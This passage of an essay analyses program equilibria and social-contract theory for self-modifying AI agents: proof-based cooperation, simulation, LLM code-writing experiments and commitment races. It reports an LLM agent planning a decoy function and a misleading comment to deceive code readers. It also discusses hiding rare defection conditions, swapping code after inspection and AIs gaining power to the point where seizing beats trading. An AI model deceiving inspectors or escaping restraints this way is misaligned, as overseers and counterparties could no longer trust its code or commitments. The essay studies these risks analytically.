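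PrudentBot therefore behaves like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, but its rules also determine what happens when it meets another PrudentBot. An argument like the one for FairBot shows that the two will cooperate. PrudentBot and FairBot also cooperate with each other.

The second test needs stronger axioms than the first. To prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot will never find a proof that this program cooperates. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that the program cooperates. PrudentBot must therefore assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic can't prove unless it is inconsistent. PrudentBot adds this assumption only for the second test, because if it used the same axioms for both, it could no longer cooperate with its own copies.

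### Programs with limited time

FairBot as described could not run on a real computer, because it would have to search through infinitely many proofs before concluding that none existed. Critch's version stops after checking every proof of up to *k* characters. Two such programs both defect if *k* is too small for them to find a proof, but Critch proves that they cooperate once *k* is large enough.

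The proof of their cooperation has to fit within the limit, which is difficult because the programs it describes mention the limit. But writing a large number takes few characters. If *k* is 10 to the power of 100, for example, it has only 333 binary digits. The proof's length grows roughly with the number of digits in *k*, while the limit grows with *k* itself, so the proof fits once *k* is large enough. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof and allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

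Nobody yet knows how large *k* has to be in practice, and *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem. To solve it, mathematicians would have to pick a proof system, check that it meets one of Critch's conditions, and use a repaired version of his argument to calculate the threshold. Levine suggests starting with two simple programs and recording the smallest *k* at which they cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have written a version of the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their theorem states explicitly where an outcome depends on an unsettled question about proof length.

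Checking every text of up to *k* characters also takes exponentially longer as *k* grows. The program could spare its rival this search by supplying the proof itself, as agents do under proof-carrying contracts, so the rival would only have to check that proof.

### Programs that simulate each other

Simulation can also work if the programs have some way to stop simulating each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

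When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. But at each level, the simulated program has a probability ε of cooperating without running another simulation. If ε is 0.1, the chain is ten programs long on average and exceeds 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies the move of the program it simulated, so both programs always cooperate.

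The outright cooperation lowers a program's payoff against an opponent that always withholds. That opponent gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. Mutual cooperation gives each program 2, so always withholding earns less as long as ε is below one half.

Oesterheld proves that this simulator and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulator will. The simulator either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates whenever FairBot does. A proof that the simulator cooperates would therefore lead both to cooperate, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

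The simulator fails PrudentBot's second test because it occasionally cooperates with a program that always defects. Oesterheld relaxes the test so that the opponent only has to defect against such a program with probability at least θ. The simulator and PrudentBot then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of these programs.

The table shows what each program would earn on average in the lorry case, with ε at 0.1 and θ at 0.9 or less.

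| Program | Against one that always sends | Against one that always withholds | Against CliqueBot | Against FairBot | Against relaxed PrudentBot | Against simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Relaxed PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Simulator | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

So firms that chose different programs from the last three could still cooperate without having agreed on a design.

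With more than two players, simulation gets harder. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. With ε at 0.1 that is 1.8, so the simulations can multiply forever. A program could simulate just one opponent at random, but it couldn't tell whether an opponent that defected was cheating or punishing the third player for cheating.

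Cooper and colleagues prevent endless simulation by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which sets how many levels of simulation remain. Every simulated program has fewer levels left than the program simulating it, so the process must end. With this shared sequence, programs can support any feasible outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without the sequence, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's less robust programs can.

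Simulation also works only if a program can't tell whether it is being simulated. Otherwise, it would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

### Language models that write the programs

People designed all these programs by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write programs for such games. They began with 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

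The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 88.0% after the researchers removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies, and 84.2% after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Some weaker models did well only when they reasoned step by step, which raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code, for example, from 40.2% to 79.7%. Models made more mistakes with programs that acted partly at random.

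An accuracy of 88% would be enough in the lorry case, where sending became worthwhile once the rival predicted correctly more than 75% of the time. But the test programs came from a public library, and the people who wrote them weren't trying to fool readers.

In the main experiments, two agents running on the model Kimi K2 played ten matches of ten rounds each. They played either the Prisoner's Dilemma or a game in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Before each match after the first, each agent read its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one of its own, which could inspect the opponent's current code during the match. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some that they could mislead their opponent when it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

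For these games, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report payoffs instead of cooperation rates. All three kinds of agent generally scored highest against the cooperative agents, which lost a few points to exploitation. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types became more common, the plain score-maximisers took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

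These results are weak evidence that inspection produces cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple rules like TIT FOR TAT, which can support cooperation in repeated games even when nobody can read code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite Hutter (2020), in which learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to settle on cooperation.

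A smaller experiment used code more directly. The researchers told agents running on DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that compared their code with the opponent's and cooperated if the two were similar. The agents wrote their programs independently and played ten games of 20 rounds. They cooperated on 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they did so on 305 of 306 moves, but they cooperated on only 37 of the other 94. The programs were therefore much better at maintaining cooperation than at starting or restoring it. The prompt also encouraged the agents to cooperate at first, so the experiment shows more about what the model can do than about what it would choose to do.

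### A plan to deceive the reader

Programs whose main purpose was to deceive appeared regularly only among agents that had permission to mislead. In one run of the coin game, such an agent worked out that its opponent always followed a simple greedy rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this from anyone reading the code, it planned to add a decoy function that looked like a simple rule and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

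The finished program contained neither the decoy nor the comment. It did predict the opponent's move, in lines that a careful reader could have found. This kind of deception relies on readers believing names and comments, and the first experiment suggests that good models don't depend on them much. Readers would find it harder to detect a program that cooperated in every case they were likely to check and defected in a rare one.

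### Policies that respond to other policies

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a December 2025 paper by Lin, Zhu and colleagues, examines how learning agents could take each other's policies into account. Such agents usually store their policies in neural networks with millions or billions of numerical weights. Lin and colleagues explain that one network can't simply read another, because it would have to be large enough to take in all the other's weights, and the other would then have to grow to read it in return. Very different weights can also produce the same behaviour. For example, reordering a network's hidden units rearranges its weights without changing its behaviour.

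A language model, again o4-mini, therefore writes each policy as ordinary code. It reads the opponent's code, writes and tests a reply, then improves the reply using error messages and a record of the resulting play. The other agent then does the same. In three simple games where players had to coordinate their choices, the agents quickly found the best outcome. In a harder game, where two agents had to meet at pieces of food to collect them, some attempts came close to the best score, but the average was unstable and fell in the later stages.

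The players in the simple games always received the same payoff, and the food game was fully cooperative. No player could gain by deceiving a partner or breaking an agreement, so the study doesn't test whether agents can verify commitments. The model also read the opponent's code only while writing the policies, and the finished policies don't read it when they run. Such a policy can suit one particular opponent, but unlike FairBot, it won't respond if that opponent's code later changes.

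### From the code on show to the code that acts

The theorems assume that each program reads the other's actual code and that this code determines what happens. A real agent might face a rival that shows it FairBot's code but runs something else. Schlegel and Sun (2025) also note in *Conditional Recall* that program equilibrium has problems when agents can modify code after inspection or can't inspect all of it.

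Suppose the rival reads the program's code on Monday and must then decide whether to send its lorry. If it sends the lorry, the rival gets 2 if the program later sends one back and 0 if it doesn't. If there is no deal, the rival gets 1. Sending is better only if the program is more than 50% likely to send one back. For that to happen as the rival expects, the code has to be genuine, it has to stay the same until Friday, and the rival has to have understood it. If each condition is 80% likely to hold, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold is only about 51%.

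That calculation assumes that these conditions fail only by accident. A cheating program needs only one of them to fail, and it can target whichever is easiest to defeat.

Special hardware could help with the first condition. Schlegel and Sun describe trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that keep even the computer's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. The chip can also give cryptographic evidence that it is running a particular piece of code, a process called remote attestation. They cite a finding that this protection slows Nvidia's Hopper processors by no more than 7%, which makes it practical for language models. They also list known attacks, including some that recover secrets from the timing of the chip's memory.

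Attestation is useful only if the code it identifies controls the lorry. A manager with a spare key could drive the lorry away while FairBot ran correctly in its protected area. The identified code might also permit changes to itself, so a program correctly identified on Monday could become one that withholds on Friday.

The rival therefore has to check both the code and the rules for editing it. The simplest rule would forbid all changes until Friday. A more flexible one might permit any change that the program can prove will not stop the lorry. But the rival can't generally prove, using the same axioms, that everything those axioms prove is true. It may have to trust the program's proofs without proving that they are trustworthy, or assume stronger axioms, as PrudentBot does for its second test.

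Predicting an agent's decision from its code is even harder when a language model makes the decision. A rival could understand every line of a short program that uses a model to decide whether to send the lorry and still be unable to predict the model's output. Cooper and colleagues say it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about the output of a large neural network, which is one reason they prefer simulation. A simulation of a language model has to use the same weights, instructions and stored memories as the real agent, and firms may not want to hand these over. Running the simulation in a protected computing environment might reduce that problem, but the model must still be unable to tell the simulation from the real decision.

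The firm could instead let the model write a short program and give that program sole control of the lorry. The rival could then read the program, or prove things about it, without having to understand the model. But the model must be unable to replace or overrule the program, so the commitment would depend on a barrier outside the agent, as it does in Hobbes's view.

Partial access may still be useful. Duclaux and colleagues extend the theory to programs that receive only some information about each other, such as answers to test questions or the name of the company that built the other agent. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information increased both how much cooperation equilibria could support and how much emerged when successful programs spread. This fits Gauthier's claim that agents need only be translucent. In the model, however, the information always depends on the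 opponent's actual program, while a real agent might be able to choose what information it gives.

### What would show that inspection works

A convincing experiment would use agents that can gain by fooling the reader. One group would write programs meant to pass inspection and then withhold cooperation, and another would write programs that honestly return favours. Each pair would meet only once, so reputation and memory of earlier rounds could not explain any cooperation. The researchers would also run the same games with the code hidden, and attribute to inspection only the cooperation that disappeared.

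The most important results are the two rates in Gauthier's argument: *p*, the chance that two honest agents recognise each other, and *q*, the chance that a dishonest agent exploits an honest one. If half the agents are honest, *p* must be more than three times *q* for honesty to be the better strategy in the lorry case. Average accuracy can hide the ratio between them. In such a population, an inspector that accepts every honest program and catches 70% of the dishonest ones is right 85% of the time, but it misses enough dishonest programs that honesty is only slightly better.

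The dishonest agents should also be allowed to substitute other code after the inspection, edit themselves before acting, and hide a rare condition under which they defect. Many trials would be necessary, because even 300 failed attempts at deception would show with 95% confidence only that such attempts succeed less than about 1% of the time. That figure would apply only to the methods the agents had tried, so they would need the chance to study their failures and try again.

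## Whether commitments made for advantage would be fair or moral

Suppose inspection works perfectly, so each warehouse program can commit itself to any rule and prove to its rival that it has. Their agreements would then be reliable, but they could still be very unequal, because a program could commit to returning only some of its rival's favours.

### Unequal bargains that both sides would keep

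Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, work out how much two players could achieve through commitments. They use "device" for anything that picks a player's move in response to the other player's device, such as a program that reads its opponent's code or a shop's promise to match any competitor's price. They prove that for any two-player game with finitely many moves, a single set of devices can support in equilibrium every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least its floor. A player's floor is the most it can get when the other player tries to minimize its payoff. In the lorry case the floor is 1, because a firm can always keep its lorry at home.

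In the proof, each player submits a lottery over outcomes, a random number and a fallback move. If both submit the same lottery, the devices combine the two numbers to draw an outcome from it, so neither player can bias the draw. Otherwise, each plays its fallback move, which holds the other to its floor payoff. The method works just as well if the lottery favours one player.

Suppose the program commits to a rule under which it withholds its lorry 40% of the time, at random, from a rival that always sends, and always withholds it from any other rival. A rival that always sends gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 on average, and the program gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Any other rival gets at most 1, so the rival does better by always sending. The rival can also commit to sending its lorry only to a program with exactly this rule, and then neither firm can gain by changing its code.

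| How often the program withholds | Program's average | Rival's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Above 50%, the rival would do better to refuse. Below that, both firms gain from the deal, but the program takes more as the total shrinks.

Kalai and colleagues require the devices to be voluntary, so either player may play the original game without committing to anything. The rival has this option and still accepts 1.2, so its consent doesn't make the terms fair. Kalai and colleagues suggest that designing sets of devices that support only "fair" outcomes may be desirable. Someone would then have to decide what is fair and prevent the players from using other devices.

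Perfect enforcement doesn't solve this problem either. In *Cooperation Un-Veiled*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a hundred people ranked by strength and a god who enforces every oath. They meet in random pairs, and the stronger person can gain by hurting the weaker. The second strongest person is almost never the victim, so he would only agree to ban acts that harm the victim about a hundred times as much as they benefit the attacker. But the strongest person has no reason to sign even that, so the second strongest would give up some power, get no protection in return, and therefore not sign either. The same reasoning applies to everyone below him. Alexander suggests that people might have more reason to sign if the outcomes of fights were uncertain or the weak could form alliances.

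### The race to commit first

The folk theorem doesn't determine which of these bargains the firms will reach. If the program reveals its 40% rule before the rival has committed to anything, the program gets 2.4, but the rival could do the same first.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such agents threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit first. Kokotajlo explains that "first" refers to what each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, not to clock time.

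If both programs adopt the 40% rule without knowing about each other, each finds that its rival doesn't always send, so both withhold and get 1, losing only the benefits of a deal. In Chicken, two incompatible commitments can be ruinous. In the version in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), each driver gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, both get −9.

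Suppose a driver can throw away the steering wheel, and there is a chance *q* that the other driver has already done so without being seen. A driver who still has a wheel swerves on seeing that the other has none. Committing is then worth 5(1 − *q*) − 9*q* = 5 − 14*q*. If two drivers who wait both swerve, waiting is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q* = 3 − 2*q*. Committing is better when *q* is below one sixth, so a driver who is fairly sure of being first should commit at once, but if both drivers are fairly sure, they both commit and crash.

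The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a similar danger in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either could verify the other's commitment. Each could agree to withdraw its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But an AI known to withdraw gives the other a reason to demand more, so both may prefer demands they can't withdraw.

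According to Kokotajlo, editable code makes this worse because an agent can make a devastating commitment by changing a few lines. Humans can rarely commit themselves so firmly. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily for everyone, she couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may make such dangerous commitments without thinking carefully first. Agents would benefit as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each benefits individually from committing sooner. They may therefore make their most important commitments when they know least. He isn't certain this will be a serious problem, and the argument is weaker for agents that expect to meet again and have reputations to protect.

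Being able to predict others can also make an agent easier to threaten. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík and colleagues (2023) study games in which one player can pay to simulate another, and ask how hard it is to determine whether simulation is useful. Simulation could backfire in Chicken. If a driver always simulates her opponent and then makes the best reply, the opponent can get 5 by committing never to swerve. The simulation reveals this commitment, so she swerves and gets 1. The commitment wouldn't have influenced her if she had been unable to simulate her opponent.

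The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that agents shouldn't simulate each other until they have committed. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

### Gauthier's rule for a fair bargain

Gauthier thought rational agents would reject the 2.4 and 1.2 bargain. In *Morals by Agreement*, he argues for minimax relative concession. A party's relative concession is the share of its possible gain that it gives up, and the parties should choose the bargain that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. With the same starting point, this rule selects the same bargain as maximin proportionate gain, the principle he adopted later.

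In the lorry case, each firm gets 1 with no deal and at most 2.5 from a deal that leaves the other no worse off, so its possible gain is 1.5. If both always send, each gets 2 and gives up 0.5, a third of its possible gain. In the 40% bargain, the program gives up 0.1, or about 7%, while the rival gives up 1.3, or about 87%. The rule therefore selects the equal bargain.

However, the result depends on what each side would get without a deal. Suppose the program can block the rival's gate at no cost to itself, which would reduce the rival's payoff without a deal from 1 to 0. The rule then gives the program about 2.23 and the rival about 1.54, because each gives up 38% of its possible gain. The program has gained from a threat under a rule that was supposed to be fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls described the principle behind such outcomes as "to each according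 to his threat advantage".

Gauthier tries to prevent this with a condition he calls the Lockean proviso, after John Locke. Nobody may bring to the bargain an advantage they gained by leaving someone else worse off than that person would have been without any interaction. The advantage from blocking the gate wouldn't count, so the starting point would return to 1 for each firm.

The program needs a reason to accept this condition. In a detailed critique of Gauthier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds two reasons in Gauthier's work for excluding threats from the bargain. The first is that rational agents wouldn't carry out threats that leave them worse off. But agents that can commit themselves could carry them out, and Gauthier defended doing so in his dispute with Parfit. The second is that threats harm both sides, so everyone would prefer to bargain where nobody can make them. This is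 plausible when the parties are equals, but the program can block the gate at no loss to itself and faces no threat in return.

Contractarians also argue that coercion makes agreements insecure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for someone who signs under threat of violence, the contract is no different from the state of nature it was supposed to replace. People coerced into an agreement often break it as soon as it is safe, but a program that has locked its code or changed its preferences might keep the agreement long after the threat has gone. More binding commitments would therefore remove one practical reason to offer fair terms.

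Agents that sincerely want a fair bargain may also disagree about what fairness requires. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each commit to punishing bullies. One thinks that bullying means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the bargain with the highest product of the two sides' gains. The other judges bullying by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same proportion of their maximum possible gains and agrees with Gauthier's rule when there are two parties. In his example, the AGIs meet years later and end up in all-out war.

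Suppose each would get 0 without a deal and could get at most 10, and only two compromises are available.

| Compromise | First AGI | Second AGI | Product of gains | Largest relative concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 5 | 45 | 50% |
| Y | 6 | 7 | 42 | 40% |

Suppose one AGI follows Nash and insists on compromise X, while another follows Gauthier and insists on compromise Y. Neither thinks it is asking for more than its fair share, and either compromise would be far better than war.

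### Refusing to reward threats

An agent could instead make unfair demands unprofitable. If the rival always rejects the 40% rule, the program gains nothing by proposing it, but both get only 1 if the program proposes it anyway. The rival could also accept with probability *p*. The program then gets an average of 2.4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 1.4*p*. This is less than the 2 from the equal bargain when *p* is below about 71%. At 70%, the program has no reason to make the demand, but the firms still reach a deal most of the time if they honestly disagree about what is fair.

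The rival would still need to decide which demands to treat this way. A rule that covers only threats of harm might not cover the 40% bargain, because the program is merely refusing to lend its lorry on other terms, and the rival would also have got 1 without any interaction.

An offer to give someone money can be coercive too. *Game Manipulators* (2023) describes a game in which the column player makes the row player a binding offer: Row can either give Column 3 euros or refuse, in which case Column will pay Row 2 euros whenever Row plays Top. Top would normally be a mistake for Row, but if Row refuses, the extra money will lead it to play Top. Column will then change its own move, leaving Row worse off than if it had paid the 3 euros, so Row pays.

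A broader rule, under which anything that leaves an agent worse off is a threat, would also cover ordinary competition. A firm that lowers its prices leaves its competitors worse off, but few people would call that bullying. An agent that punished price cuts as threats could start the conflicts its rule was meant to prevent.

Timing is another difficulty, because a policy of never giving in deters only those who know about it before they commit. The Center on Long-Term Risk's discussion of its agenda includes the objection that a threatener may already have committed because it expected a different policy. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) reaches a similar result for agents that commit one after another. An agent that commits first can sometimes deter a threat with a threat of its own, but the agent that commits last can't, because the others have already committed.

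### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on what is fair might still agree to make their conflicts less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained before. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties that would go to war over a territory but could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

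Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct such an improvement for their version of Chicken, in which the second driver can also concede, giving the first driver 8 and herself 0. She would never normally do this, because swerving is always better for her. Before playing, the drivers commit to act on what they write on two slips of paper. Each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve", and they carry out the arrangement for that pair of words.

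| First driver's word / second driver's word | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare / dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery gives a 5/12 chance of a crash, and otherwise both swerve |
| Dare / swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays her 3 |
| Swerve / dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays her 5 |
| Swerve / swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and the first pays her 4 |

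Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons as before to write "dare" or "swerve". If they choose as they would have in the original game, the change leaves neither worse off and at least one better off. They don't need to agree on how the original game would have gone, which is useful because each might have expected the other to swerve.

Agents that can't read each other's code may still be able to make promises that others can check afterwards. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies several kinds, including disarmament, in which a player promises not to take certain actions and the others can see whether it keeps that promise.

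DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that renegotiate. Suppose two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses these payoffs, and the third is worth 1 to both. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both sides get 0. An assistant that insists on its favourite slot could add a clause that applies only when the other has a matching clause and their demands conflict. Both would then accept the third slot and get 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, every agent prefers to add some clause of this kind. An important assumption is that others won't bargain harder against an agent because it is willing to renegotiate.

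That assumption may not hold. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, in which insured people take bigger risks. An AI that would have demanded 50% might demand 60% once it knows a failed negotiation will do less harm. If its counterpart hasn't agreed to the arrangement, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. Agents might also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would leave them with a new bargaining problem.

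In another proposal, an agent modifies itself so that its successor has a surrogate goal, a new concern that enemies can threaten without hurting anything the original agent valued. For example, the successor might dislike threateners burning their own money. It must take such threats as seriously as ordinary ones, or nobody will make them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a language model to rewrite a scenario by swapping one threat for another, including threats to burn money. The new threat must be as credible as the old one and as burdensome to the threatener.

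The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a developer could rule out surrogate goals by accident. If an AI may never change its values without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal when nobody is available to approve it. But a misaligned AI could misuse the exception the Center suggests for such cases.

Even when these arrangements work, they aren't fair in themselves. In the revised game of Chicken, a driver who dares still gets a payoff of 5 against one who swerves, so a bully keeps all the bargaining power it had before. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts keeping bargaining power unchanged as an advantage, because demanding more would make conflict more likely and demanding less would make an agent easier to exploit.

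### Advantage as a reason for decency

Even if both firms committed to the equal bargain, they might have done so only for profit. Many people would say this is the wrong kind of reason to treat someone decently.

Carlsmith illustrates the objection with a selfish man who beats up a homeless person for fun and gets away with it. Gauthier can say that the man acted irrationally, because he would have done better overall as someone disposed to keep a mutual agreement against such violence. But this makes the beating a complicated mistake about his own interests, like saving too little for retirement. On this account, the victim's pain matters only because it affects what the victim would have agreed to, whereas we would expect a decent person to feel guilty about the pain itself.

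Carlsmith used to think this objection was decisive but now gives it less weight. If an agent's reasons depend on what it cares about, most other theories give an agent that cares about nobody no reason to behave well. Gauthier at least tries to provide one. People who do care about the homeless man can still care about him for his own sake. Everyday morality also includes plenty of reciprocity and concern for reputation, and people often find morality a burden.

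Carlsmith has other objections that he hasn't withdrawn. Gauthier wants people to follow terms they would have accepted in a bargain that never took place. Carlsmith imagines an eccentric who would pay ten million dollars to anyone willing to become disposed to tear out some hair whenever they hear "Eureka". Most people might accept, but that gives them no reason to tear out their hair if nobody has made the offer. Gauthier has to explain why his imaginary bargain matters when countless others don't. This is a problem for a general morality based on imagined agreements, but not for the lorry agreement, which the firms really made. Carlsmith also doubts that refusing to cooperate with bullies would prevent coercion, and objects that parties too weak to bargain get no protection.

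Defenders of Gauthier can answer the wrong-reasons objection by arguing, as MacIntosh does with his comparison to children, that an agent's motive for making a commitment doesn't settle what sort of commitment it has now. Gauthier also expected people who benefit from working together to become genuinely concerned for each other. Carlsmith points out that this depends on human psychology, so other kinds of agent may not develop the same concern. But an agent that can edit its preferences could give itself this concern directly.

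Whether a program is concerned about its rival depends on how it behaves when concern no longer benefits it. Suppose one program dislikes breaking agreements with rivals that can read its code, and another dislikes leaving its rival without a promised lorry. Both send their lorries while the rival can read their code. If the rival loses that ability, the first program stops sending lorries, but the second continues. The second is concerned about the rival even if it adopted that concern for profit. A firm that only wants money would usually choose the first program, because that program earns the same trust while its code can be read and can cheat afterwards. The firm would choose the second if its partners expected to lose access to the code and therefore insisted on that program.

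But an agent that really cares about its partner is also easier to exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Susan Dimock's worry that bargaining can exploit people's concern for others, especially that of women in cultures that train girls to put others first. A program that values its rival's payoff as much as its own would value the worse side of the 40% bargain at 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6 and no deal at 2. It could protect itself by settling the terms before it changes its preferences, but it would lose that protection if the rival later asked to renegotiate.

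## Where the assumptions of human social contracts fail

Between them, Hobbes, Hume and Rawls assumed that the parties to a social contract are about equally strong, that each has settled interests and remains the same person, and that some principles would be too hard for anyone to live by. Self-modification weakens all of these assumptions. For example, a program that agrees to terms on Saturday and edits its preferences on Sunday is no longer quite the party that agreed. A contract for self-modifying agents therefore needs terms that a human contract can leave out.

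### Rough equality

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that nobody is strong enough to be safe, because the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in intelligence, since everyone is content with their own share of it. People of equal ability have equal hopes, so two who want the same thing become enemies, and the safest course for each is to overpower the other first. Even the strongest therefore have a reason to prefer peace.

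In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that justice binds people only where it is useful. Property rules are useful when people have neither plenty nor a desperate shortage, and when they favour themselves but can learn to be fair. Philosophers now call these conditions the circumstances of justice. Nobody blames shipwrecked sailors for grabbing whatever will save them, and people who were perfectly kind to each other would not need to settle who owned what. Self-modifying agents could create some of these exceptions themselves. Hume's theory implies that if every firm's program came to care about the others as much as about itself, the programs would no longer need rules about lorries.

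Changes in strength are more worrying. A secret plot to delete a program achieves little if the program keeps a copy elsewhere, and enough copies of one program amount to an alliance. Suppose a program could seize its rival's lorry and keep its own, but would lose *c* in doing so. Seizing would be worth 3 − *c*, so trading, which is worth 2, is better only while *c* is above 1. If *c* starts at 8 and each monthly improvement to the program halves it, seizing becomes better after the fourth improvement, even if the program's preferences stay the same.

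A program could also stop needing anyone. Once it owns enough lorries to get more than 2 without a deal, the equal bargain no longer benefits it. Hume imagines a solitary being with everything it needs to survive and reproduce, and thinks it would be as incapable of justice as of conversation.

The rival can see this coming, and by Hobbes's reasoning it has a motive to attack while it still can. To avoid that, the two programs would have to agree to limit the winner before they know which of them will win. Suppose each expects that one of them will soon be able to take 3 every time and leave the other with 0. A pact to keep trading fairly would give each of them 2. A program that puts its own chance of winning at *w* expects 3*w* without the pact, so it should sign if *w* is below two thirds. If each rates its own chance at 70%, neither signs, though they can't both be right. Hobbes thought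 nearly everyone overrates their own wisdom similarly. The pact must also restrain the winner once nobody can punish it, so it would have to rest on preferences or code that the other side could check beforehand.

### Who is left out

This kind of pact protects only agents that might have won. Hume imagines rational creatures living among us that are too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us and they could own nothing, because society "supposes a degree of equality". *Hume on Resentment* points out that these creatures can obey, give up possessions and resent their position, yet have no part in the conventions that create rights.

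Hume says that humans stand in this relation to animals. He adds that Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" the same of them, and to drop all restraints of justice and even humanity. The word "imagine" is important because the strong can treat people as Hume's creatures even when those people could take part in a contract.

If programs become more powerful than us, humans could become the weak party. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that on contractarian views, AIs that could greatly help or harm us may deserve more weight in the contract. The same reasoning would give less weight to people who could do neither. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn that weighting parties by bargaining power comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". They add that this approach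 gives no guidance to a strong party that wants to help the vulnerable. Carlsmith similarly objects that parties too weak to bargain get no protection.

Philosophers have tried to bring weak humans back into the contract, mostly in debates about disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lawrence Becker's argument that many disabled people already contribute, or could with suitable help, and that insurance could provide decent care for the rest. It objects that healthy people have less reason to pay the full premium. A recent back-up would protect a self-modifying agent more cheaply than insurance, even against the accident Suber warns of, in which a single misplaced parenthesis leaves a machine paralysed and unable to repair itself. Any insurance these agents did buy would cover broken programs but not humans, because a program has no reason to fear becoming human.

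Anita Silvers and Leslie Pickering Francis argue that people who depend on others contribute by trusting them, because widespread trust makes agreements easier to enforce. That contribution is worth less to agents that can inspect each other's code.

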